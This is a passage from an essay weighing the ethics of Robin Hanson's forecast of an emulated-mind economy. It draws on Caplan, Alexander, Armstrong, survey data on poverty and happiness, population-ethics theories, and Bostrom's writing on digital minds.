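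If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on opening mines, building factories and perhaps colonising planets without anyone benefiting. Alexander called this the "Ascended Economy" and compared it to a strategy game in which players gather resources to make weapons to conquer territory that contains more resources. He considers it a dystopia, though he reads Land as disagreeing. He placed the em economy partway towards it, with ems who have lost their leisure closer to it than ems who still have some.

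Many readers questioned the idea, and Alexander himself raised serious doubts in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* He could imagine a closed loop in which one company made mining robots out of steel and another used the robots to produce more steel, with each accepting the other's product as payment. But he noted that companies sell to people, directly or through other companies, and that people ultimately own every company. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one, so he thought one could form only by accident.

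Accidents do happen, and he mentioned two pricing programs that kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than 20 million dollars. He also worried about long chains of companies in which each layer serves the one below it slightly badly. If each of a hundred layers directed 99 per cent of its effort to what the layer below wanted, about 37 per cent of the effort at the far end would still serve people. If each directed 95 per cent, only 0.6 per cent would. These numbers are invented, and real companies that drift so far usually lose their customers, but the example shows how an economy could become mostly pointless without anyone intending it.

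Alexander didn't expect this future because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive too suddenly for an economy to form around it. But he thought Hanson's assumptions would lead to something like it if ems were not an important part of the workforce.

Even with ems in the workforce, the economy looks much like the steel loop, since ems would mostly make the hardware that runs more ems. Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Caplan's blog, asked why the humans in charge would let resources go to simply increasing the number of ems. A defender of Hanson's forecast can answer that the ems themselves benefit, but this is true only if they are conscious.

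### Caplan's complaint

Bostrom feared that competition might eventually remove consciousness from ems, but Caplan doubted that ems would be conscious in the first place. He complained that Hanson had assumed they would be without arguing for it. Hanson calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word that Caplan thinks almost everyone would reserve for biological humans. Hanson replied that nobody could read a book that kept replacing "people" with a reminder that these were machines that acted like people. Caplan said that he wasn't asking for awkward language, but that writing mostly about ems made sense only if they were literally conscious.

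Caplan is right that consciousness matters if the aim is to judge an em economy, but not if the aim is only to forecast it, since wages, cities and copy clans would be much the same if ems felt nothing. In a 2016 Econlib post, he wrote that preferring trillions of unconscious machines and no humans to the present world could well be "the greatest normative error ever made".

Caplan's post starts from the fact that each of us observes only our own feelings and has to infer everyone else's. Outward signs can mislead us. A diary contains statements about feelings, and *War and Peace* expresses subtler ones than a mouse ever will, yet we attribute feelings to the mouse and not to the books. A chess program responds to its opponent, but nobody wonders whether raising the difficulty makes it start to feel. A monk who has taken a vow of silence gives almost no sign of his thoughts, but we don't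 doubt that he has them. Caplan concluded that enthusiasts who attribute feelings to anything that acts as if it has them forget how many things can imitate the outward signs.

This is a good argument against judging by behaviour alone, but a much weaker one against ems being conscious. Books and chess programs work nothing like a brain, whereas an em would reproduce a brain's activity neuron by neuron. Tom Davies, one of Caplan's readers, replied that he believed other people were conscious because they were built as he was, and that he thought an em that processed information exactly as he did would be conscious too.

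Caplan had rejected that step in a 2009 exchange with Hanson. Hanson argued that scientists have taken brains apart and found only cells sending signals, with "no mysterious other stuff there". Caplan answered on Econlib that nobody can see pain through a microscope, so failing to find it there doesn't show that it consists of signals. He thought that if neuroscience showed anything about feelings, it was that they need a biological brain. He added that someone could put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, but not by running a simulation of one.

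Caplan is right if pain is like wetness, which a simulated storm doesn't produce. But a simulated calculator really does add, and if pain is like addition, an em can suffer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) that most scientists and philosophers of mind accept that consciousness could exist in physical systems very different from ours. That view counts against Caplan's claim about biology, though someone could accept it and still doubt that running a program is enough for consciousness.

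Several readers put a harder case to Caplan. Suppose a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so her behaviour never changes. If she has no feelings at the end, either they vanished with one particular neuron or they faded while she went on sincerely saying that nothing had changed. A commenter called Craig replied that if a surgeon replaced neurons with lumps of plastic, the patient would eventually die, although no single lump would make a noticeable difference. He was right that small steps can add up to a large loss. But the plastic patient would gradually stop talking, while the woman with artificial neurons would behave as she always had, so Caplan would have to explain what she had lost.

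Hanson doesn't think that waiting for real ems would settle whether they are conscious. In an argument that readers quote on Overcoming Bias, he says that if ems had the same pattern of signals as we do but didn't feel, they would still tell us that they felt. This makes an em's testimony nearly worthless as evidence, even when she says she is glad to be alive. One reader objected that we could look inside an em, just as we can read a program's code to see whether it computes 2+2 or only prints "2+2=4".

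An inspection of that sort would give more reason to think the first ems were conscious than later ones, because the first ems' code would closely follow a brain's activity. Each rented module and each tweak that saved hardware would loosen that match, while employers would still want workers who talked pleasantly to clients. After enough changes, an em who spoke warmly about her childhood might work less like the brain she was copied from than like a language model trained on the original woman's diary.

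## Is a life of hard work at subsistence pay worth living?

Suppose ems are conscious and most of them work nearly all their waking lives for little more than the cost of their hardware. Hanson thinks such lives would mostly be worth living, meaning better for the ems than no life at all. This is a low standard. We can think a medieval peasant's life was worth living without wanting to swap places with him, and Hanson grants that poor lives usually contain less joy than rich ones. Whether ems' lives would meet the standard depends partly on what makes a life good for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about that.

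### Three theories of a good life

Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families in *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think a life goes well for someone if it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists think it goes well if she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, and their lists usually include friendship, knowledge, achievement, freedom and love.

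Imagine an em who specialises in tax law. In each day she experiences, she works for 12 hours, sleeps for 8 and spends 4 with her team. She likes her colleagues, takes pride in her work and doesn't wish for any other life.

A hedonist would add up the value of each hour in the em's day. Suppose an hour of leisure is worth 4 points to her, where 0 is neutral and a negative number means she would rather have been unconscious. The table shows the total for her day, and for a spur who works a ten-hour shift and then ends.

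| Value of an hour's work | The em's day | The spur's whole existence |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 28 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | −10 |
| −2 | −8 | −20 |

If the work is slightly unpleasant, the em's evenings make up for it and her life is still worth living. The spur has no evenings, so a hedonist would call her existence worth having only if an ordinary working hour is at least slightly pleasant.

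For a desire theorist, the tax specialist is doing very well, perhaps better than a restless billionaire. The usual worry is that people can want too little. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have long been poor often learn to want only what they can get, and we don't normally conclude that their poverty has stopped being bad for them. The em's case is a little different. Her employer copied her because she already wanted little besides work, so hardship didn't shrink her desires. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep if she knew the alternatives well. A copy of a successful lawyer who remembers holidays, children and a garden could pass that test, but a copy whose employer had edited out her interest in such things might not.

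An objective-list theorist would credit her with achievement, friendship and knowledge of tax. She would score badly on freedom and play, and on children if she has none. But objective-list theorists rarely specify how many goods a life needs to be worth living. Someone who accepts such a list can therefore think her life impoverished but still worth living.

### Hanson's case

To readers who find near-subsistence wages frightening, *The Age of Em* says, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that almost all humans lived on them until a few hundred years ago and that a billion still do. This challenges the view that an em's life would be too poor to be worth living, because the same judgment would seem to apply to nearly everyone who has ever lived.

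Hanson defended those lives more directly in the blog post *Poor Folks Do Smile*. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he says people keep asking why he isn't horrified by trillions of ems living near subsistence. He answers that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction. For readers who find this too abstract, he recommends a documentary, which he hadn't yet seen, about Haitians who play, tell stories and remember their dead with laughter. He also cites a survey whose five happiest places were Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico.

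Our horror at subsistence life may come partly from our own wealth. Discussing the biologist Paul Ehrlich's account of a taxi ride through crowded streets where people ate, washed, slept and begged, an essay on Econlib argues that the sight of poverty almost certainly upsets rich visitors used to comfort more than it upsets the people who live with it. That is a good reason to distrust a tourist's reaction, but it doesn't tell us how the people in the street felt.

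Hanson's ems would escape hunger and sickness, and would mostly have jobs that were at least modestly challenging. He thinks their poverty would carry little shame, because nearly everyone around them would be poor too.

Hanson's most persuasive example concerns work rather than income. *Jiro Lives Worth Living* discusses Jiro Ono, the subject of the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, who at 85 had been making sushi for more than 70 years. He preferred to work all day, seven days a week, and repeated the same movements in search of tiny improvements. Hanson had seen nobody call this a tragic waste of a life, and many viewers thought it exemplary.

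Hanson then changes Jiro's life one step at a time. He first imagines that Jiro isn't rich and gives his sushi away, but has enough food and warmth. Then he imagines a man with the same skill and fascination who makes plywood. Next, every other plywood maker improves until this man is merely average, though the work feels the same to him except that he no longer feels superior. Finally, Hanson imagines trillions of copies of the few hundred most dedicated workaholics, healthy and fed but earning little more than subsistence. If each earlier life was worth living, it is hard to say at what point that stops being true.

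For a hedonist, very little changes from step to step, provided the absorption in the work survives. A desire theorist should hesitate at the third step, because a man who wanted above all to be the best in the world would no longer have what he wanted. Hanson treats superiority as a feeling that comes and goes during the day, but the ambition to be the best may be what keeps such people at work for 70 years.

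The film also shows what an objective-list theorist might find lacking in Jiro's life. He speaks of his wife in the present tense, yet she barely appears. The critic Roger Ebert, whom Hanson quotes, wondered whether Jiro had any regrets, and whether a lifetime in an occupation you love is enough. Hanson's argument requires only that Jiro's life be better than nothing, even if it is incomplete, and it seems strong on that point. Jiro's example is weaker evidence about ordinary workers, because he is a rare man who found the job that suited him. Whether ems would enjoy their work depends on whether employers would find a billion such matches.

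### Is normal poverty still bad?

Caplan thought Hanson's appeal to history made the prospect sound worse. In his critique on Econlib, he imagined telling middle-class American parents that their child would live on a subsistence wage. He thought no parent would feel better on hearing that nearly every animal and most past humans had done the same.

Caplan is right that something can be common and terrible. Before modern medicine, parents commonly buried several of their children. But the American parents are comparing their child's poverty with the comfortable life they expected for her. They would be distressed even if they were sure her life would be worth living, so their distress doesn't show that she would be better off never existing. The example shows that Hanson's attempt at reassurance fails, but it doesn't answer his challenge about our ancestors.

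Caplan had been more cheerful about subsistence seven years earlier, in *Good News About Subsistence* (Econlib, 2009). Hanson had argued, much as Bostrom did, that families who want many children would eventually outgrow any economy and bring income per head down to subsistence. Caplan agreed that this would eventually happen to flesh-and-blood humans, but thought it might take a long time. He added that a family could protect itself by having fewer children and investing the savings in land and other assets that become more valuable as the population grows. Its descendants would become a smaller share of humanity without dying out.

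He also warned against misreading the word "subsistence". The average person could support only two children, but could still have superb entertainment, art and science, because these would become cheap compared with children. Anyone willing to have one child fewer could afford an enormous amount of fun.

Little of this reassurance applies to ems who live on wages. A human couple who earn just enough to feed themselves and two children would have twice what they needed if they had no children. An em who decides not to make a copy saves nothing, because the copy would have paid for its hardware out of its own wages. Making fewer copies leaves members richer only in clans that own capital, such as the small, rich clan in Bostrom's model. The point about cheap entertainment does apply to wage-earning ems. In another Econlib post, Caplan reported that he and Hanson had almost completely agreed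 that humans would stay well above subsistence and the far more numerous machines would not.

### The Brave New World objection

The citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) have nearly everything Hanson promises ems, including food, health, entertainment and full employment. The state conditions them before birth and in childhood to like the jobs it has planned for them, and a drug called soma relieves their bad moods. Most readers still see the book as a warning, which suggests that food, steady work and contentment are not all that matters in a life.

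A consistent hedonist has to accept that Huxley's world is good, at least for the people in it. An objective-list theorist can fault it for having no families, no serious art and almost no freedom. Desire theorists fall somewhere in between, because the citizens get what they want but the state decided what they would want.

Hanson's defenders can reply that a world can be much worse than it should be and still be full of lives worth living. A reader may be appalled by the way Huxley's state stunts its lift operators and still doubt that they would be better off never existing. Defenders can also reply that Hanson's ems would keep much of what Huxley's citizens have lost. He expects them to have close friends, rivalries, romance of a milder kind than ours and a love of work that they developed for themselves. This second reply depends on employers leaving those minds mostly alone. If employers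 edited an accountant until she cared only for ledgers, she would be much more like the lift operators than like Jiro.

### Clinging to life while unhappy

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on the risks of advanced AI, questioned the evidence itself, arguing that copying could favour minds that cling to life while unhappy. Wanting to live and enjoying life usually go together, but someone can want to live without enjoying life, just as an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives her pleasure. An economy of copies would multiply the people who agreed to exist, whether or not they then enjoyed their lives.

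In a hypothetical em economy, two clans start out equal in size and skill. Every month, each em gets one offer to make a copy for a new job. One clan refuses the one offer in ten that looks miserable, while the other accepts every offer. After 24 months, roughly the length of Hanson's em era, the clan that accepts every offer would make up about 77 per cent of the population and hold all the miserable jobs. The example assumes that unhappy workers are as productive as happy ones, which Hanson denies.

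Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living, and so would prefer that they had never existed. Armstrong would then have to see people like himself as a rare exception, Hanson said, and would naturally want to stop change so that such people stayed dominant. Hanson also said that any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly enough, but that individuals need not feel terror of it, because terror depends on their psychology and how they think about death.

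Armstrong answered that he would rather past lives had been better than more numerous. He denied wanting a future full of people like him, and said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian outcome. He objected to a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

This refutes the charge that he was protecting his own kind, but it doesn't settle whether a peasant's life in 1300 was worth living. Another participant argued that a moral theory has to guide choices about the future and needn't judge the past. That reply seems too easy, because if the peasant's life was better than nothing despite hunger and dead children, critics need to explain why an em's life without either would be worse than nothing.

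Hanson's reply doesn't fully answer the objection either, because Armstrong was worried about what copying would select for. The same worry weakens Hanson's evidence about the past. Natural selection gave all of us a dread of death, so we would expect poor people to want to live whether or not their lives were good for them.

Wanting to go on living also differs from being glad to have lived. A 56-year-old translator who read the exchange had no wish to die, and mentioned a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to. But the translator would have asked why on earth anyone would want to create another person to live the same life so far. So a poor person's wish to go on living is weak evidence that her life has been good. How she feels from day to day is better evidence, and social scientists have asked many people about that.

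### What poor people say about their lives

Hanson cited a survey of how happy people said they were. The results look very different in the Gallup World Poll, where people in most countries rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. The Nordic countries average more than 7, while several of the poorest countries average less than 4. Nigeria, which led Hanson's list, ranks far from the top. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) concludes that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view some outsiders have of it.

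Both sets of results could be accurate. A person can laugh with her neighbours every evening and still rate her life a 3 because she knows that other people have clean water and doctors. Neither scale marks the point where a life stops being worth living, and nobody has shown that someone who gives a score as low as 3 would be better off never having been born.

We can't survey medieval peasants, and they left few records of their feelings. In *Contra Pritchard On Liberal Happiness*, Alexander estimates that economic growth has raised happiness by three points out of ten since their time, though he admits the comparison is difficult.

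Higher incomes don't always raise happiness. *The Price Of Glee In China* (2016), also by Alexander, reports a Brookings analysis of five sets of survey data, which found that the Chinese became less happy during their growth boom. The fall seems to have been worst among the poorest. In *Things Probably Matter* (2016), Alexander suggests that people may judge their lives by what seems normal to them, though he warns that this will sound ad hoc. Germans in the ruins of Berlin in 1948, for example, may have been unhappy partly because they remembered the city before the war. By this reasoning, as he acknowledges, many Chinese people should have been delighted by the change, because they grew up in a very poor country.

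If he is even partly right, Hanson's ems could fare badly at first. The earliest ems would be copies of successful professionals and would remember good salaries and free weekends. Ems made from scans of children would have less to miss, and after centuries of em history, few would expect anything but hard work at subsistence pay.

The survey most favourable to Hanson covers people who have little money but do not live in modern slums. McGill University says it is the first large-scale survey of happiness in small, non-industrialised communities living close to nature, and that its results differ from those of global polls. The researchers interviewed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities, where only about two-thirds of households had any cash income. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and four communities scored above 8, as high as the happiest rich countries.

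These communities show that people can live satisfying lives on very low incomes. But their members have land, relatives nearby and control over much of their time. An em working 12 hours a day in a rented virtual office would have a similarly low income but otherwise live very differently.

### Shorter or poorer

In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) surveyed nearly 20,000 people online in seven countries about how they weigh poverty against years of life. Each respondent imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug could add between 1 and 40 years, but paying for it would leave them below the national poverty line for the rest of their life.

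Decerf and colleagues varied the numbers in these questions to estimate what share of a year's welfare people think they would lose by being poor. Suppose someone with ten years left could take a drug that would give her twenty, all in poverty. If she takes it, she must think a poor year is worth at least half as much as a year at her present standard of living. The table gives their estimates when respondents count distant years as much as near ones. The final column gives the share of welfare that remains, based on the average.

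| Country | Share lost, median | Share lost, average | Value of a poor year (non-poor year = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.64 | 0.56 | 44 |
| South Africa | 0.91 | 0.68 | 32 |
| India | 0.88 | 0.69 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 0.92 | 0.72 | 28 |
| United States (2025) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 26 |
| Indonesia | 0.95 | 0.75 | 25 |
| Colombia | 0.97 | 0.80 | 20 |

Decerf and colleagues suggest a working figure of 0.75, at which losing one year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. Their respondents' median answers are more extreme. A median of 0.95 implies that the typical respondent would rather live four more years at their present standard than 44 in poverty. When some respondents were asked to guess what most people in their country would choose, 67 per cent guessed a life free from poverty that ended at 50, and 33 per cent guessed a life in poverty that ended at 75.

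These answers make it very hard to argue that poverty matters little. They are weaker evidence against the claim that poor lives are worth living. At the working figure, 75 years in poverty are still worth about as much as 19 comfortable years. But the method couldn't have given a negative value, because it assumes that a year in poverty is never worse than being dead. It counts a year in poverty as worth exactly zero to respondents who said that such a life wouldn't be worth living and who always refused the drug.

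Most respondents weren't poor, so they had to imagine becoming poor. Decerf and colleagues showed some of them photographs of homes at the relevant income, but this barely changed the answers. The poverty line was about 950 dollars a year per person in Nigeria and 16,800 dollars in the United States. Even allowing for lower Nigerian prices, an American at the line could buy several times as much as a Nigerian at the line, yet Americans thought poverty would take more from their lives than Nigerians did. We would expect the reverse if respondents had been thinking mainly of hunger and disease. They were probably judging the fall from what they were used to, and an em who had never known anything but subsistence would not suffer that fall.

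The Nigerian respondents were internet users with more education than most Nigerians, so their answers can't represent those of the very poor. In the half of the survey where the drug cost half of the household's income, people who said this would make them poor gave lower estimates, averaging a loss of 0.54. Decerf and colleagues treat that figure as a lower limit, partly because respondents may have expected to make up some of the money by working more.

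An em couldn't work more, because she lacks time. At 12 hours a day with no days off, she would already be working 84 hours a week. No respondent was asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid that schedule. Jiro would presumably give up none, but he chose those hours and could have stopped.

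## How should an enormous population of modest lives be valued?

Suppose Hanson is right that most ems would have lives worth living, though with less leisure and joy than the luckiest people today. There might be trillions of ems. To judge whether their economy would be better than the present world, we must decide whether a vast number of modest lives can be worth more than a smaller number of very good ones, which is a question in population ethics.

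In an invented example, a small world has 10 billion people with excellent lives, at welfare 80, and a large world has 10 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at welfare 1. A life at welfare 0 is exactly as good for the person who lives it as no life at all. Nobody can measure welfare this precisely, but the numbers show how sharply the main theories disagree.

### Four ways to compare the worlds

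In *Population Ethics*, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) write most of the theories as formulas, where N is the number of people and Q is their average welfare.

| View | Formula | Small world | Large world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 800 billion | 10 trillion | Large |
| Average | Q | 80 | 1 | Small |
| Critical level of 5 | N × (Q − 5) | 750 billion | −40 trillion | Small |
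| Person-affecting | None | Depends on who already exists | Depends on who already exists | Depends on what happens to them |

On the total view, a population is better if its total welfare is higher, however that welfare is distributed, so creating a person at welfare 10 is as good as raising a living person from 70 to 80. On the average view, only welfare per person matters, so 10 trillion people at welfare 1 are no better than one person at welfare 1.

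A critical-level view is like the total view, except that an extra person improves the world only if her welfare is above some fixed level. If that level is 5, each person in the small world adds 75 to its value, while each person in the large world subtracts 4, even though she is glad to be alive and harms nobody.

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this as being in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On these views, whether the large world is better or worse depends on how we get there. If 10 billion people are alive now and lose their lives or savings to make room for ems, the change is bad. If they keep everything they have, adding the ems is neither good nor bad. If they grow richer because they own shares in the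 companies that employ the ems, the change is good, though not because the ems are happy.

Many people who hold such views add that creating a miserable person is bad, although creating a happy one isn't good. That makes the em economy very hard to defend. If one em in a million had a life at −10, the large world would contain 10 million such lives, and the nearly 10 trillion lives worth living would do nothing to offset them.

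### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit noticed in *Reasons and Persons* that the total view leads to a result he found hard to believe. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members had lives barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit also reached it by an argument that doesn't assume that view. Suppose there are 10 billion people at a welfare level of 80, and another 10 billion are added at 22, who take nothing from anybody. It is hard to see how adding people who are glad to exist could make things worse. Now suppose all 20 billion people are at 52 instead. This raises the average from 51 to 52 and increases both total welfare and equality, so most people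 would call it an improvement.

Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with 65 per cent of the welfare that the better-off group had before. After ten rounds there are 10.24 trillion people with welfare of about 1.1 each, which is nearly the same as the large world. Anyone who prefers the small world has to say which step was wrong.

The two steps in each round correspond to different events in an em economy. If humans keep their property and live well on their investments, as Hanson hopes, only the first step has happened. Many poorer people have joined the rich, and no wealth has been moved from one group to the other. A critic who calls this outcome repugnant has to explain why it would have been better for the ems not to exist, since the poverty of most of its members is not reason enough. The second step would need a policy or a theft that moved human wealth to the ems.

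Chappell and colleagues collect several reasons to distrust our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, and may picture the 10 trillion as a crowd not much bigger than the 10 billion. They also tend to imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Parfit sometimes described it as a life of "muzak and potatoes", and some philosophers doubt that such a life would be worth living. Finally, people may judge which world they would rather live in instead of which is better.

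All three replies could affect how readers react to Hanson's book, but the total view has an implication that they don't make much easier to accept. Suppose 99 per cent of the ems were at 1 and the remaining 1 per cent, 100 billion people, were at −50. The total would be 4.9 trillion, still six times that of the small world. Someone who holds the total view has to accept misery for more than ten times as many people as are now alive, in exchange for lives barely worth living for the rest.

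### What the alternatives cost

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has results that seem worse. Adding 10 trillion ems at 1 to the 10 billion people at 80 would lower the average to about 1.1. Adding 10 billion people in torment at −50 would lower it only to 15, so the average view implies that we should prefer to add the tormented people.

With a critical level of 5, adding the 10 trillion ems would count as a loss of 40 trillion. Adding 400 billion people with welfare of −80 would count as a loss of only 34 trillion, so adding the miserable people is also the better option on this view. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

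A critical level also works very badly for an economy of spurs. If a human life of 80 years is worth 80 points, an equally pleasant hour is worth about a ten-thousandth of a point. If each spur counts as a separate person, her life would fall almost 5 points below the critical level however much she enjoyed her hour. On the total view, it makes no difference how many people the same happy hours are divided among.

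Chappell and colleagues think that critical-range theories may fare better. On these theories, adding a life whose welfare falls within some range, say between 0 and 10, makes the world neither better nor worse, and not exactly equal either. One version counts a world as better than another only if it comes out ahead at every critical level in the range. The large world comes out ahead at a level of 0 and behind at a level of 10, so neither world is better. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic results, but we also can't say that the small, excellent world is better, though many people feel sure that it is.

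Several proofs show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. So a reader who finds Hanson's economy appalling can't reject it just by pointing to the Repugnant Conclusion, because any alternative to the total view will also have an appalling result.

### Where the verdict changes

The table shows how good an em's life would have to be for a world with 10 trillion ems to be better than a world of 10 billion humans at 80. In one version the humans remain at 80 alongside the ems, and in the other the ems replace them.

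| View | Humans stay at 80 | Ems replace the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Above 0 | Above 0.08 |
| Critical level of 5 | Above 5 | Above 5.075 |
| Average of those alive at the time | Above 80 | Above 80 |
| Person-affecting | No level is enough | No level is enough |

With so many ems, human welfare barely affects the result on the total view or the critical-level view. Even with a tenth as many ems, the thresholds in the right-hand column would rise only to 0.8 and 5.75. On the total view, the result depends almost entirely on whether a typical em's life is worth living.

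The threshold of 80 for the average view is too high if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, which is how Chappell and colleagues define a population. Suppose 110 billion people have died, with an average lifetime welfare of 20, and 10 billion are alive, with an average of 80. The overall average is then 25, and adding ems with welfare above 25 would raise it. This lower threshold helps Hanson, who argues that ems would escape the hunger and disease that most people in history endured.

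Hanson also seems to put em lives well above 1. Under his post on workaholics, a commenter who is evidently Hanson asks whether workaholics' lives are within an order of magnitude of being worth as much as typical human lives. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias understood him to be claiming that they were worth at least half as much. If a typical human life is at 80, which is generous, workaholics would be at 8 or more by the first comparison and 40 or more by the second. At 8, the em economy would be better than the present on the total view and on a critical-level view with the level set at 5, but not on the average view. At 40, it would also be better on the version of the average view that counts the dead.

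A life at 40 is far from barely worth living, so the Repugnant Conclusion fits Hanson's forecast less well than readers might assume. But another commenter wrote that if em lives were only worth living, the arrival of ems would be "moderately good" at best, and that to be glorious the lives would have to be "awesomely fun".

### Hanson's numbers and Caplan's horror

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three futures from 0 to 10. Hanson objected that he had written The Age of Em as an expert on facts, not values, and that his own values should not affect the book's quality. He still rated each future over its whole length, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best. His ratings are on Econlib.

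| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Humanity reaches the em era | 5 |
| Humanity reaches the em era and biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan wrote that this was what he had expected and feared. He thought treating imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress made Hanson's other baffling moral views look sensible by comparison. He was sure Hanson would be horrified if he saw robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Caplan wasn't worried that extinction would happen, but he said that if it did, no disaster in history would compare, and creating even infinitely many ems would not make up for it.

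Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 in the value of the whole future "is a HUGE harm", because that value is huge. He is right that the harm would be huge. If the scale ran from an empty universe to one with a trillion trillion good lives, a tenth of a point would be worth 10 billion trillion lives. About eight billion humans are alive today, less than a trillionth of that number, so counting only the victims' welfare would put the loss far below 0.1. Hanson doesn't explain why he gave the loss of biological humans that much weight. He may have thought that they would contribute something to the later future, or he may just have wanted a number slightly below 5.

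But his reply misses Caplan's main point, which was about the trade more than the size of the loss. Even if the em era were sure to kill every biological human within a year, Hanson would rate it 2.9 points above a future without AI. On his numbers, the 30 per cent chance of extermination that he allowed as an upper limit in the Soho Forum debate would lower his rating by only 0.03 points.

The ratings also don't show that Hanson values ems' modest lives very highly. His reason for the 5 was that reaching the em era would give civilisation a decent chance of continuing further, so most of the 3-point gain could come from whatever follows the ems. And because 0 is the worst possible future, the scale doesn't show where good futures begin. If the worst future were as bad as the best was good, an empty universe would score 5, which can't be what Hanson meant.

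Hanson also accused Caplan of valuing only creatures made of the right atoms, and called this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". Caplan's stated reason is that he doubts ems would be conscious. If they weren't, each would have a welfare of 0, and no number of them would add anything on any of the four views. One reader, Peter Gerdes, concluded that Hanson's ratings were reasonable if ems had experiences. He also doubted that extinction would be permanent, since a society able to emulate brains could probably make human eggs and sperm from scratch.

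Some people who think ems would be conscious may still side with Caplan. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers think we should conserve humanity as something valuable, much as we might conserve an old building instead of replacing it with a better one. This gives us a reason to regret our extinction that no amount of new welfare could cancel. Yet that reason might not apply to every future without human bodies. Mogensen imagines billions of emulated minds with a psychology and virtual bodies much like ours, and says many people would see this as very different from what we usually mean by human extinction. If we want to conserve minds like ours, early ems would preserve much of what we care about, and heavily edited ems would preserve much less.

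### What Bostrom commits himself to

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) is often read as a defence of the total view. In it, Bostrom calculates how many people could live if we settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumes that it has 10 trillion stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. That is enough for 10^38 people at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 a second. With only biological humans, at 10 billion per star, the loss is still over ten trillion potential lives a second.

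The larger number counts simulated people, who would be much like ems. Bostrom assumes that their lives would be worthwhile, and calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think that even present lives usually are. He adds that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a life worth living. This may be true, but Bostrom's writing on competition suggests that it might not be enough, because firms competing at subsistence wages might know how to give their workers good lives and still be unable to afford it.

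The paper concludes that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom thanked Hanson, among others, for comments.

Bostrom states what follows from a type of utilitarianism without saying that he holds it. He argues that the conclusion also holds for people who value relationships, noble character or beauty, as long as one person's good life doesn't count for less because many others have good lives too. He allows that diversity might be part of the good, and that it could increase more slowly as the population grows. This matters for ems because a trillion ems copied from a thousand people would contribute a trillion people's worth of happiness but perhaps only a thousand people's worth of variety.

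For someone with a person-affecting view, the paper reaches a different conclusion. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a terrible disaster but one comparable to poverty and disease. Any of them who might live long enough to benefit from settling space would have a reason to want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judges policies from the same two perspectives. From the person-affecting perspective, what matters is the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. From the impersonal perspective, existing people get no special weight, and creating new lives worth living has great value ("the more happy lives created, the better"). He doesn't choose between them. In the last sentence of the book, he says reducing existential risk is our main moral priority "at least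 from an impersonal and secular perspective", which allows for different priorities from other perspectives.

He used the other standard in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside digital minds, along with other "arcane" questions that he calls important but harder to handle. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could give them 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen their expected lives as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 97 per cent. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, someone who is evidently Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered.

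Bostrom has calculated that avoiding one percentage point of risk could justify a delay of 10 million years, and also that even a 97 per cent risk might not justify any delay. The two results don't contradict each other, because each follows from a different view about who counts. Neither shows how Bostrom himself would value a large population of new minds.

### Sharing with ten trillion newcomers

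Bostrom comes closest to a verdict in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), written with Carl Shulman, which discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare from a given amount of resources than humans do. Copying, low living costs and fast hardware could all make digital minds super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce.

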